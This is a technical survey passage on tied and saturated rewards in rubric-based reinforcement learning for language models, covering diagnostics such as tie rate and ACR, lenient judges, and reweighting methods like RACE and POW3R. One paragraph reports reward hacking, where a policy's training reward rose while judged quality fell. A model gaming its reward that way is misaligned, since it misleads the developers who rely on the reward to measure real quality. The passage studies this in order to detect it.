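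Criteria about avoiding mistakes are often easy to meet because an answer can pass them by saying very little. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for writing and refining rubrics, screens for this problem. One of its examples is "Does not fabricate data", which an evasive answer meets by giving no data. The suggested replacement requires the answer to use the specific values in the prompt. The screen makes an exception for safety criteria that have to be negative.

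Criteria can also be too easy because their writer had weaker answers in mind. A writer who compares early answers tends to focus on what they leave out, and later answers may all include it. The steepening curve in Tian and colleagues' runs fits this explanation.

Lenient judges can make a demanding criterion easy to pass. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a stent who asks how often to get checkups and whether this depends on the region. One criterion required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The model wrote only that guidelines differ by region, but the judge gave it credit.

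Fan and Yoon tested how common this is with 1,000 answers that had passed a criterion. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that met the requirement and left the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the answers it had originally passed, and GPT-5.4-mini still passed 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed generic statements instead, the two judges passed 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Some deletions may have been incomplete, which would make the judges look more lenient than they were, but the pass rates are too high to dismiss.

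This matters for the first count in this section because Tyagi and colleagues also used GPT-5.4-mini as their judge. They used a different prompt, and in their own check its verdicts matched a stronger model's 93.6% of the time. But agreement on ordinary answers does not rule out leniency toward answers that lack the required content, so some criteria may have counted as saturated only because the judge passed answers that should have failed.

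Stronger judges make similar mistakes. In a case from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a criterion required a programmer to combine similar software tests. GPT-5.4 passed the work because some tests had been combined, although other repetitive tests remained. Judges also sometimes fail work that meets a criterion, which can make a saturated criterion look informative.

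Finally, a criterion may be saturated because every answer does what it requires. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* gives the example of an emotional support criterion for whether a model recognizes signs of a crisis and directs the person to professional help. The wording is already concrete, but leading models still score near the top because safety training has taught them all to do this.

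## How to tell saturation from other causes of tied scores

A group's scores can tie even when its criteria have not become too easy. The answers may be near-copies of one another, the judge may be passing work that should fail, or the answers may all be equally bad or equally good. Each cause needs a different fix, and harder criteria help only when the answers differ in ways the rubric does not reward. The checks below start with those that use numbers training already produces and end with those that need new answers and extra judge calls.

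### Log the scores and the verdicts

For each group, a developer should log the mean reward, the reward spread and the tie rate. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs whose rewards are practically the same. RACE, the training method that Chen and colleagues propose, defines it as

tie rate = (number of pairs with |rᵢ − rⱼ| < ε) / (G(G − 1)/2)

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the rewards of two answers and ε is a small tolerance. A group of eight has 28 pairs, so if seven answers tie and one differs, the tie rate is 21/28, or 75%.

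RACE starts by treating a group as uninformative if its spread is at most 0.03 or its tie rate is at least 0.70, and leaves such groups out of the policy update. Because either condition is enough, a group with seven perfect answers and one that scores zero counts as uninformative, although its spread is 0.33. A group split six to two has a tie rate of 0.57 and stays in. In groups of eight, the tie threshold therefore discards every group in which only one answer's score differs from the rest. This removes many judge errors, but also rare real failures.

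The log should also record each criterion's pass rate, because answers can get the same total while passing different criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that, on the 5,000 HealthBench prompts, a single total varied less within groups than any of the separate rewards for different classes of criteria. If verdicts on some criteria differ within a tied group, the weighted sum is causing the tie, and the criteria themselves may be fine.

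### How RACE adapts its thresholds

A spread of 0.03 means something different on a 10-point scale than on a rubric with 20 criteria. Chen and colleagues therefore set their starting thresholds from the first 50 training steps and adjust the two reward thresholds after each policy step. They aim to set aside 20% of groups. If q is a running average of the share actually set aside, the error is

e = (q − 0.20) / 0.20

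The spread threshold then falls by 0.003e and the tie threshold rises by the same amount. If q is 30%, e is 0.5, so the spread threshold falls from 0.03 to 0.0285, the tie threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.7015, and slightly fewer groups qualify. If q is below 20%, both thresholds move the other way.

The target may have been unreachable in Chen and colleagues' own run. Their method sets aside exactly tied groups even when the spread threshold is zero, and these groups made up 22–29% of the total each time the team counted them. If those counts are typical, the thresholds would have kept tightening until the method set aside little except exact ties. The share of groups set aside is therefore a poor measure of saturation, and a developer who copies this method should log exact ties separately. Adapting the thresholds raised the average score on eight benchmarks only modestly, from 72.1 with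 fixed thresholds to 73.0.

### The Advantage Collapse Rate

To summarize ties across a whole batch, He and colleagues propose the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR), the share of groups with almost no reward spread:

ACR = (1/N) Σⱼ 1(σⱼ < τ)

Here N is the number of groups, σⱼ is the reward spread of group j, and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The cutoff τ is usually one millionth, so in practice the ACR counts exact ties. Computing the ACR takes almost no extra computation because GRPO already calculates each spread.

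He and colleagues tested whether the ACR early in training predicts a poor run. They trained models on mathematics problems in 245 setups, combining five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes. The average ACR over the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy (R² = 0.617). The fitted line predicts a final accuracy of about 48% for a run with an early ACR of 0.1, and about 37% for one with 0.5.

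This correlation may not hold for rubrics. The setups differed in ways that affect both the ACR and final accuracy. A small model on hard problems will produce many groups of wrong answers and finish with low accuracy, even if the ties do little harm. Group size also changes the ACR, since two answers are more likely to tie than eight. A developer who compares checkpoints of one run, with the model and group size fixed, will see much less of this variation, so the ACR may be less predictive there.

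Ties in rubric training also tend to be at high scores. In Chen and colleagues' rubric training, nearly all the tied groups had high scores, whereas in one of He and colleagues' mathematics runs, all the answers were wrong in 24.8% of groups and all were right in 15.2%. A rising ACR in rubric training could therefore accompany an improving policy, so its relationship with final quality could be weaker or reversed.

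Unlike a mathematics checker, which gives a right-or-wrong reward with few errors, a rubric gives fractional rewards from a judge that makes mistakes. One mistaken verdict can break a tie and lower the ACR without adding useful signal. He and colleagues leave such soft or noisy rewards to future work. They also found that a low ACR doesn't ensure the best accuracy, even in mathematics. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes answers more random, from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the ACR from 0.46 to 0.08, but accuracy peaked at temperatures of 0.3 to 0.5. For rubric training, the ACR is best used as a warning to run the checks below.

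### Why a high, flat mean reward looks like success

Saturation can produce the same curve a developer would hope to see from a model that has learned its task, with the mean reward climbing to 0.95 and leveling off. This happens because the mean can stay high after the differences in reward that drive learning have disappeared.

We may learn little from the overall level of the scores. In Chen and colleagues' figures, the average reward spread fell from 0.073 to 0.064 between about step 50 and step 700, while the share of groups in which every answer scored at least 0.8 rose only from 74.4% to 75.8%.

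Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, suggest logging the share of answers whose advantage is close to zero. When they trained agents to operate phone apps, the share with an advantage between −0.01 and 0.01 rose from 14% to 48%. They also note that a tied group can still change the policy if the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With no reward differences to oppose it, the penalty pulls the policy back toward that model.

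A lenient judge can also give answers higher rewards than they deserve. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The training reward rose sharply, while the reward from a panel of three stronger models improved much less and then leveled off. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide, describes a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Before calling a plateau a success, a developer therefore needs a second reward curve, measured on held-out prompts by a judge not used in training.

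### Separate high ties from low ties

The group's mean reward shows whether the answers tied at a high score or a low one. There is no standard cutoff, but the 0.8 and 0.2 that Chen and colleagues use in their counts are reasonable starting points. When a tie falls between them, the answers usually all pass some criteria and all fail others, so the developer has to look at the pass rates.

RACE's routing rules don't include this check. They classify an uninformative group by how varied its answers are, regardless of its mean score, so a tie among eight different but failing answers would be blamed on the rubric. This did little harm in Chen and colleagues' run, where ties at low scores were rare, but it would matter much more for a weak model or a harder set of prompts.

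When scores tie near zero, the software is the first thing to check. Verma recommends starting with the spread within the group, the code that extracts the final answer and any reward for formatting. In *RuACT*, the judge is prompted to record every criterion as not present if it can't find a usable final answer. If that happened to all eight answers in a group, every requirement would look unreachable, and every penalty would look saturated because no faults would be recorded.

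If the answers are complete and still fail, the policy needs help to produce better ones, not harder criteria.

### Check whether the answers differ

For a high tie, the next question is whether the policy wrote eight different answers or one answer eight times. RACE measures this in two ways. The first compares wording, using trigrams, which are sequences of three consecutive words or tokens:

distinct-trigram ratio = number of different trigrams in the group / total number of trigrams in the group

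The other measure compares meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and RACE averages the distance between every pair:

mean embedding distance = 2/(G(G − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Here zᵢ is the embedding of answer i, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If both measures are low, RACE labels the group "diversity-collapsed" and leaves it out of the policy update. It labels any other uninformative group "rubric-failed", also leaves it out, and saves a pair of its answers for training the rubric writer. Groups that pass the reward thresholds go to ordinary GRPO.

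The published cutoff for the distinct-trigram ratio, 0.05, is too low to detect groups of copies. Eight identical answers with no internal repetition have a ratio of one eighth, or 0.125. The ratio would fall below 0.05 only if each answer also repeated itself heavily. RACE would therefore rarely detect a group of copies, and would usually attribute the tied scores to the rubric. A developer can find a better cutoff by measuring the ratio for deliberate near-copies and for answers known to be different. For groups of eight, the cutoff has to be above 0.125.

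Low text diversity predicts ties only moderately well. *Selective Rollout* (2026) measured how much agents' actions varied partway through simulated household tasks and checked whether their final rewards tied. When one tied group was compared with one untied group, the untied group's actions were rated more varied about 77% of the time. Differences in wording are also weak evidence of differences in quality. Two answers can give the same advice in different words, while a wrong dose may change a single trigram and barely move the embedding. Varied text is therefore enough reason to have a judge examine the answers more closely, but not to write a new rubric yet.

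### Ask an independent judge

The independent judge should first answer the same yes-or-no question as the training judge. If it fails some of the answers that the training judge passed, the criterion was not saturated, and the training judge was too lenient. *Rubric Dropout* tracks this with an "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the training judge passes but a stronger judge from another model family rejects. Computing this fraction only for the criteria that appear saturated would show how much of the saturation comes from the training judge's leniency.

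Whether criteria look saturated can depend heavily on the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three frontier models. On medical prompts, 4.4% of GPT-5's verdicts were passes that the majority rejected, compared with 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 37.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. With a judge as lenient as Qwen3-30B-A3B, many criteria could look saturated while the answers still had obvious faults.

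If the stricter judge also passes every answer, it should grade them on a finer scale. In the finer grading mentioned earlier, *RuACT* showed its second judge the prompt and one criterion, but not the earlier verdicts or the other answers. It measures the variation in the scores as

V = 4 × Var(q₁, …, q_G)

where the q values are the judge's scores for the G answers. Scores between 0 and 1 can have a variance of at most 1/4, so V runs from 0 to 1. It was above zero for 71% of saturated criteria and 29% of unreachable ones. The gap suggests that judge noise does not explain all the differences under saturated criteria, since noise would affect both kinds. But the comparison isn't perfect, because answers that completely miss a requirement can all get zero, which leaves less room for noise.

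A V above zero is weak evidence by itself, because a judge can give the same answer different scores. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) had two OpenAI models score answers to 29 questions 50 times. Changes in the judge's score for the same answer accounted for 44.7% of the total variance. The share could be higher in a saturated group, where the real differences are probably smaller than those between answers to unrelated questions. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), even the most consistent judge gave the same verdict three times running in only 61.3% of cases on a set of chat questions.

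Grading the answers twice shows whether the same ones score higher both times. If the two sets of scores are strongly correlated, the differences between answers are probably not random, but they could still reflect a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that each model scoring essays made its own consistent errors, so repeated grading made a biased estimate more precise. The second grading should therefore come from a different model family if the budget allows.

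A final comparison should omit the rubric, because answers can differ in ways no criterion covers. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. If an independent judge sees a clear difference only without the rubric, the rubric is missing a criterion.

### Resample before calling a criterion saturated

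Eight passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 32 passes the limit is about 9%, and with 64 it is about 5%. The developer needs to judge the extra answers only on the criteria in question, so going from 8 answers to 32 takes 24 more judge calls per criterion.

Most saturated labels in *RuACT* were still accurate when the same model wrote new answers, 98.25% of which met the criteria that had looked saturated. The labels were much less reliable for Tian and colleagues' video-script criteria, perhaps because the extra score levels gave each new script more ways to fall short.

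Resampling also helps with criteria that look unreachable, but returns diminish quickly. In *RuACT*, doubling the new samples from 32 to 64 raised the share of these criteria met by at least one answer from 17% to only 21%. Past that point, the developer would do better to change the kinds of answers the policy produces than to keep sampling.

### Three groups worked through

The following groups are constructed. All three count as uninformative under RACE's starting thresholds, but each needs a different response.

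| Measure | High scores, varied texts | High scores, near-copies | Low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | seven at 1.00, one at 0.95 | eight at 0.95 | five at 0.20, three at 0.25 |
| Mean reward | 0.994 | 0.950 | 0.219 |
| Reward spread | 0.017 | 0 | 0.024 |
| Tie rate | 75% | 100% | 46% |
| Distinct-trigram ratio | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

This group has high scores and varied texts. The ACR would miss it because its scores aren't all the same, and GRPO would strongly discourage the answer that scored 0.95. An independent judge finds that this answer did meet the one criterion it was marked as failing, and agrees with the passing verdicts.

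The judge then grades the eight answers from 0 to 1 on the most heavily weighted criterion. It gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, so V is 0.08. A judge from another family gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, so V is 0.07. The two sets of grades have a correlation of 0.87, so both judges score mostly the same answers highly. The policy writes 24 more answers, and all of them pass. The criterion is saturated and doesn't capture a difference in quality, so the developer should make it more demanding.

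**High scores on near-identical answers.** Suppose each of eight answers contains 300 trigrams. The first contributes 300 different ones, and each of the other seven adds 12 new ones, for a total of 384 out of 2,400. The ratio of 0.16 is well above RACE's cutoff, so RACE would classify the tie as a rubric problem. But the answers are nearly identical, so the criteria had almost nothing to distinguish. The developer should sample more varied answers, perhaps at a higher temperature, and run the checks again. If the new answers differ in quality and still tie, the rubric is saturated.

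**Low scores.** The tie rate is below 0.70, but the scores are still too close together for the group to be informative. RACE would again classify this as a rubric problem, because the texts vary. But the mean score is only 0.219, so the policy is failing the prompt. The developer first checks that the answers are complete and that the judge has read them correctly. If so, the criteria are already hard enough, and the policy needs a hint or partial credit.

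### From finding to action

*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) sorts remedies for saturated groups by whether they change the training data, the sampling of answers, the reward or the advantage. The table uses the first three categories. Changing only the advantages of tied answers can restore an update, but it can't show which answer is better.

| Finding | Likely cause | Action | Where to intervene |
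|---|---|---|---|
| Totals tie, but some criteria are informative | Differences cancel in the weighted sum | Change the weights or how the scores are combined | Reward |
| Low tie, with missing or cut-off answers | Software fault or length limit | Fix the extraction code or raise the limit | Sampling or reward |
| Low tie, with complete answers | The policy can't yet do the task | Give hints or partial credit, and don't add harder criteria | Sampling or reward |
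| High tie, with near-copies | The policy repeats itself | Skip the group, sample more varied answers and retest | Sampling |
| A stricter judge fails some answers on the same criterion | The training judge is too lenient | Change the judge or make the wording more exact | Reward |
| Some new answers fail the criterion | The criterion is nearly saturated | Keep it, and use larger groups if the failures matter | Sampling |
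| Independent gradings agree on differences under a criterion that all answers pass | The criterion is saturated | Subdivide or replace it | Reward |
| Judges agree on a difference only without the rubric | The rubric omits something important | Add a criterion for it | Reward |
| Judges see differences, but disagree about which answers are better | Judge noise or different biases | Don't reward the differences, and ask a human expert if the prompt is important | Reward |
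| No judge finds a difference in varied answers, with or without the rubric, even after resampling | The policy has probably learned what this prompt can teach it | Retire the prompt, and test it occasionally in case performance slips | Data |

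## Skipping tied groups and reweighting the existing criteria

A developer can often get more training signal from a rubric without changing its criteria, by skipping tied groups, sampling more answers or changing how the verdicts are combined. Most of these remedies need few extra resources, but they can't separate two answers that meet exactly the same criteria, because any reward calculated from the verdicts alone must be the same for both. Separating them requires new information, such as a judge's direct comparison of the two.

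### Dropping tied groups and drawing others

Tied groups add nothing to the update, so the simplest remedy is to replace them. The 2025 training system DAPO does this with dynamic sampling, which discards each tied group and samples more prompts until the batch is filled with groups whose rewards differ.

Skipping tied groups means sampling more groups to fill a batch. If a share t of groups tie, the developer needs 1/(1 − t) times as many on average, which is 1.32 times as many at the 24.5% tie rate that Chen et al. counted. He et al. measured a factor of 1.8 for mathematics problems, where ties were more common. With a rubric, the judge has to score the answers before the developer can see that they tie, so each discarded group also wastes judge calls.

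When *RuACT* added a capped version of dynamic sampling to ordinary GRPO, without DAPO's other changes, Qwen3-4B's average on two medical benchmarks rose from 45.59 to 47.78. RuACT's own method, which subdivides saturated criteria and teaches the policy to meet unreachable ones, averaged 48.23, so dynamic sampling alone produced 83% of the improvement. The two methods scored almost the same on held-out prompts from the training dataset (56.29 for dynamic sampling and 56.34 for RuACT's method) and differed more on HealthBench (39.27 and 40.12). With one training run per method, the overall difference of 0.45 could easily be chance. Dynamic sampling does nothing about saturated criteria inside groups that don't tie, so a developer can also use both methods.

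Dropping tied groups without replacing them can also help, even though those groups weren't contributing anything. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.0% to 67.1% with dropping alone and to 68.3% with replacement. Dropping probably helps because each update is an average over groups. With 62.4% of the answers still in use, each remaining group counted about 1.6 times as much. On easier problems, both methods gained less than a point.

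In RACE, Chen and colleagues' method, the filter also removes groups whose rewards differ only slightly. The policy's average score fell from 73.0 to 70.8 when they switched the filter off. But a variant that kept the alternating training and filtered only groups with collapsed advantages scored 70.9. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing the nearly tied groups, in which GRPO would turn tiny differences into full-strength updates. The comparison is inconclusive because that variant also lacked the stored examples that RACE uses to train its rubric writer.

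Dynamic sampling saves updates by skipping tied groups, but it can keep the wrong ones. In the earlier case of eight equally good answers, four criteria and a judge that wrongly fails 1% of verdicts, about 28% of groups pass the filter, all because of judge errors. The filter also discards groups like the warfarin example, where one answer was clearly better but the rubric gave both full marks, and it can't recover anything from those prompts.

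### Larger groups and better-chosen prompts

At a 95% pass rate, doubling a group from 8 answers to 16 raises the chance that at least one of them fails the criterion from 34% to 56%. Sampling eight answers for each of two prompts instead would yield 0.67 untied groups on average. Spreading answers over more prompts gives more untied groups at any pass rate, because each extra answer in a group is less likely than the last to be the one that breaks the tie.

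So larger groups make most sense when a particular prompt matters or the developer wants more accurate advantages. On mathematics problems, He and colleagues found the best balance between compute and useful updates at six to eight answers. Larger groups also contain more judge errors. In the example above, going from 8 to 16 answers raises the chance of at least one wrong verdict from 28% to 47%.

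Another option is to train on prompts where the policy's answers still earn different rewards. He et al. chose 500 mathematics problems of medium difficulty because very easy and very hard ones both produce ties. Selecting by difficulty works less well for rubrics, because their criteria can be easy to satisfy even when the prompt is hard. It would be better to select prompts by how much their rewards have varied in the past.

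But such a record may not exist. The *RuACT* training run drew 12,800 groups from a set of 17,926 prompts, so the average prompt came up less than once. Sampling eight answers to every prompt beforehand would take about 143,000 answers, more than the 102,400 in the run itself. Those answers would also come from the untrained model, so they may differ on criteria that the trained model always meets. Tracking spread is practical when the prompt set is small enough for each prompt to come up several times during training.

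### Adding artificial rewards

He and colleagues propose a way to get an update from tied groups without new answers. Their method, AVSPO, adds artificial rewards to the list when it calculates the mean and standard deviation. These are just numbers, with no answers behind them. If all the real answers earn 1, and the method adds K artificial rewards, their values are

1 − k/(K + 1), for k = 1 to K

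If there is only one artificial reward, its value is 0.5. When all eight real answers have a reward of 1, the nine rewards have a mean of 0.944 and a standard deviation of 0.157, so each real answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.944)/0.157, or about +0.35. The update therefore reinforces all eight answers equally.

The number of artificial rewards grows with the ACR, the share of groups that tie:

K = G × √ACR, rounded up

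At first, the method acts only when the ACR exceeds 0.5. In groups of eight, that means adding at least six artificial rewards, which raises the shared advantage to about +0.73. The threshold adapts during training. When all the answers earn zero, the artificial rewards are positive, and the update makes them all less likely.

Reinforcing eight passing answers equally can help if the policy sometimes fails the prompt, because making them more likely takes probability away from failures that the sample missed. If every answer the policy could write would pass, the equally weighted updates cancel out over many samples, as they do with a learned baseline.

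The results in mathematics are strong. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 74.1%, well above the 68.3% for dynamic sampling, at no extra sampling cost. But much of the gain comes from groups in which every answer was wrong. In a test on a smaller model, He and colleagues applied the method to each kind of group separately:

| Groups that receive artificial rewards | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
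| None (ordinary GRPO) | 58.6% |
| All answers correct | 60.8% |
| All answers wrong | 63.2% |
| Both | 67.2% |

Only the gain of 2.2 points for all-correct groups is relevant to saturation, and the reported margins of about ±1.5 make it uncertain. He and colleagues also report that the share of all-correct collapse fell from 15.2% to 4.2% in that version. Reinforcing correct answers would normally make all-correct groups more common, so this share was probably measured with the artificial rewards included. If so, the drop shows that the method broke ties as designed, but it isn't evidence that the policy's answers became more varied.

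Artificial rewards are riskier with a rubric than with a mathematics checker. The seizure answer described earlier met all ten criteria despite naming the wrong enzyme for a related disease. If every answer in its group had scored full marks, artificial rewards would have reinforced that error along with the rest of the answer.

### POW3R: giving more weight to informative criteria

POW3R, a method from Tyagi and colleagues, instead raises a criterion's weight when some of the policy's answers pass it and others fail, and lowers the weight when they all pass or all fail. The criteria belong to categories such as truthfulness or visual reasoning, and each category keeps an equal share of the total reward.

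Each criterion has a factor αⱼ, which starts at 1 and multiplies its human-assigned weight wⱼ. After a round of training, POW3R takes the pass rate pⱼ and calculates how much the verdicts varied:

gⱼ = √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + ε)

Here ε is 0.0001. It divides gⱼ by ḡ, the weighted average of g in the same category, and sets a target between fixed limits:

target = 0.5 + 0.5 × gⱼ/ḡ, limited to the range 0.67–1.5

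The factor then moves a fifth of the way toward the target:

new αⱼ = 0.8 × old αⱼ + 0.2 × target

If nothing in a category varies, the target is 1. The limits stop POW3R from dropping a saturated criterion, in case the policy starts to fail it again.

Here is a constructed category with three criteria and eight answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answers that pass | Target factor | Weight at target |
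|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1.31 | 5.3 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 1.04 | 5.2 |

An answer that meets C but not B beats one that meets B but not C under the human weights, but loses to it under the target weights. The factors move so gradually that the same verdicts would have to recur for 13 rounds before the order reversed. After one round, the weights of B and C are 4.25 and 5.04.

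### What POW3R achieved

Tyagi and colleagues tested the method on HealthBench's English prompts and on their own 10,000 tasks about images, with three starting models for each. They compared it with the untrained model and three other rewards: full credit only for a perfect answer, the usual weighted sum, and a version that balances the categories but keeps the weights within them fixed. GPT-5.4-nano judged the training answers, and GPT-5.4-mini the test answers. Results for trained models are averages of three runs.

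POW3R came first in 24 of 30 comparisons. It had the highest rubric score for all six combinations of model and dataset, 3.7 to 6.2 points above the untrained model. It also most often met every required criterion on the image tasks, but on HealthBench it led on that stricter measure for only one of the three models. The other 18 comparisons used external image benchmarks, and POW3R came first in 14 of them, usually by less than a point.

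Part of this improvement came from balancing the categories rather than from adapting to the policy. Averaged over the six combinations, balancing raised the score 1.0 point above that of the ordinary weighted sum, and adapting the weights added another 1.2 points.

The abstract's claim that POW3R reaches the same plateau in 2.5–4 times fewer steps rests on a detailed count for one model on the image tasks:

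| Score on validation prompts | Weighted sum | Balanced categories | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45.0 | step 249 | step 166 | step 83 |
| 46.0 | step 249 | step 332 | step 83 |
| 47.0 | step 415 | step 415 | step 166 |
| 48.0 | step 581 | step 581 | step 166 |

The published speed-ups compare POW3R with the slower of the two baselines in each row. Compared with only the ordinary weighted sum, the speed-up is 2.5 to 3.5 times. These ratios are rough because the researchers measured the score only every 83 steps. POW3R was the only reward to pass scores of 49.0 and 50.0, both by step 249.

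### Why the wider reward spread doesn't explain the gains

Tyagi and colleagues attribute the gains to a clearer reward. When they applied POW3R's weights to stored answers, the share of weight on constant criteria fell by 8–12 percentage points, and the average reward spread before normalization rose by 25–37%.

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so reducing the weight of a saturated criterion A doesn't change the advantages if B and C keep their ratio. Deleting A has the same result. Reweighting this way doesn't reduce the number of exact ties either, because multiplying a spread of zero still gives zero.

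Any effect of POW3R must therefore come from changes that the normalization doesn't cancel. One possibility is a change in the balance between informative criteria, as with B and C. Another is a change in the balance between categories. Suppose one category contains a saturated criterion and an informative one of equal weight, while every criterion in a second category is informative and splits the answers evenly. At the target factors, the informative criterion in the first category rises from 50% to 69% of that category's reward, so it gains influence relative to the criteria in the second.

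Changing the balance can also break ties between answers with different verdicts, but it doesn't always. In the earlier example, two answers gave the formula and two gave the dose, and both criteria had the same weight and pass rate. If the criteria also belong to the same category, POW3R gives them the same factor and the tie remains.

These shifts were small. Within each category, the factors had an average standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.09 over training, so most weights moved by less than about 10%. It is surprising that such small changes would cut training time by more than half.

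The timing raises a further doubt. According to Tyagi and colleagues, the factors start at 1 and change only after an epoch, normally a full pass through the training prompts. Until then, POW3R's reward is identical to the balanced-category reward. Yet POW3R passed 46.0 by step 83, while the balanced reward took until step 332. Covering the 8,000 training prompts in 83 steps would require about 96 prompts per step, but the published batch settings imply at most 32. Either the factors change more often than the description suggests, or something else produced the early lead.

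Later experiments by other teams found smaller and less consistent effects. *RuACT* tested a simplified version that sets the weights using only the current group. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* and *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran POW3R as a baseline. Each row below uses its own benchmarks, so only the differences are comparable.

| Experiment | GRPO | Reweighted | Difference |
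|---|---|---|---|
| *RuACT*, Qwen3-1.7B | 45.04 | 45.27 | +0.23 |
| *RuACT*, Qwen3-4B | 56.52 | 57.28 | +0.76 |
| *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Qwen3.5-4B | 73.8 | 74.7 | +0.9 |
| Shen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 54.77 | 52.98 | −1.79 |

The first three results come from single training runs. In the last result, most of the loss came from a writing benchmark, on which POW3R scored 55.97 and GRPO scored 61.98. Reweighting is worth trying because it needs no extra judge calls. But a developer should expect a gain of about a point at best, and should include balanced categories as a baseline.

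### Weighting by variance alone

DIVA, a method by Cook and colleagues, takes the idea further. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* tested a version that sets each criterion's weight to the variance of its verdicts plus a small constant. In a group of eight answers, a criterion that half of them pass has a variance of 0.25, so it gets more than twice the weight of one that a single answer fails, which has a variance of 0.11.

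This reweighting pushes the weights of constant criteria close to zero, which affects the advantages no more than deleting those criteria would. It does change the ranking of answers that differ on informative criteria, but variance is a questionable basis for ranking them. A dangerous error that only one answer makes will count for less than a stylistic difference that splits the group in half. In that experiment, DIVA scored 73.1, below GRPO's 73.8, on a measure that weights criteria by their assigned points.

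### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* replaces the weighted sum with a method called Rubric Response Theory. The method assumes that each answer has a hidden quality z and estimates it from the answer's whole pattern of passes and failures. The probability Pⱼ of passing criterion j follows the testing formula introduced earlier, with difficulty bⱼ, discrimination aⱼ and the cumulative normal distribution, Φ, as its curve. The probability of the full pattern is the product of Pⱼ for every criterion passed and 1 − Pⱼ for every criterion failed. The method multiplies this probability by a bell curve centered on zero, which makes extreme values of z less plausible, and uses the z that maximizes the result as the reward.

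A small neural network predicts aⱼ and bⱼ from the text of the prompt and the criterion. As the policy improves, the method uses new verdicts to update the network. It alternates between estimating each answer's quality with the network's current predictions and adjusting the network so that those estimates better explain the verdicts.

Suppose a rubric has three criteria of equal weight, with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and that every aⱼ is 1 and we use a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One answer fails only the hardest criterion, and another fails only the easiest. A weighted sum gives them the same score, but the inferred quality is 0.34 for the first and 0.25 for the second. An answer with a quality of about 0.3 would fail the easiest criterion only 10% of the time and pass the hardest 24% of the time. Failing the easiest criterion is less likely, so it moves the estimate further.

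If the formula used the logistic curve instead of Φ, the ranking would depend only on the sum of the aⱼ values for the criteria passed, and these two answers would tie again. With every aⱼ set to 1, Φ separated 83.3% of answer pairs with equal pass counts on medical prompts, but only 39.3% on science prompts. Most of the remaining pairs probably met exactly the same criteria. No version of the formula can separate those, because identical verdicts produce identical curves.

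A saturated criterion can still change the gaps between answers under this method. It multiplies every answer's curve by the same factor, but curves with different shapes shift by different amounts. This could matter a good deal, since 52–81% of criteria had the same verdict for every answer in the groups examined. The effect occurs only if the answers have at least two different patterns of verdicts.

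With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method raised the average share of criteria met on four datasets by 1.7 points over GRPO. The gains were larger on criteria that the untrained model often failed, at 2.8 to 5.6 points in most difficulty bands on the medical and science prompts. But the average was 0.2 points below GRPO for Qwen3.5-2B and only 0.1 points above it for Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition was trained only once, and the published confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between runs, so the 1.7-point gain could be partly luck.

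The method also makes the strong assumption that every criterion measures the same underlying quality. A rubric that asks for both brevity and completeness violates this assumption. When the researchers added artificial judge errors, the method preserved the correct advantages better than counting the criteria met if the errors were concentrated on particular criteria, but worse if they were spread evenly across all of them.

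Its most practical benefit may be that the judge can check fewer criteria. Once the network has estimated how hard each criterion is, the method can choose the ones whose verdicts should be most informative about the current answers, and skip those that are far too easy for them. Checking half the criteria this way gave an average score within 0.1 points of GRPO's with every criterion, and shortened each training step by 24–29% on the medical and science prompts.

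### Training on one group of criteria at a time

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* sorts HealthBench's criteria into five classes: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. Each stage of training uses the reward from only one class. For models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, average scores over five random seeds were 1.1 to 2.6 points higher than with a single weighted sum. The order of the classes also affected the results.

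The paper attributes the improvement to reward variance, which was 0.10 for the weighted sum and 0.16–0.20 for the separate classes. The objection to POW3R's explanation applies here too, because GRPO removes differences in scale within each group. A better explanation is that alternating training uses each class in turn at full weight. If accuracy favors one answer and completeness favors another by the same amount, a weighted sum can tie them, while alternating training learns from both differences.

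Alternating can also create ties. If every answer meets the criteria in the current class, the group contributes nothing, even if the answers differ on other classes. Answers that meet the same criteria tie in every stage. The method therefore suits rubrics where differences between answers cancel out in the total. A developer can recognize this from tied totals with varying pass rates.

### Comparing answers directly

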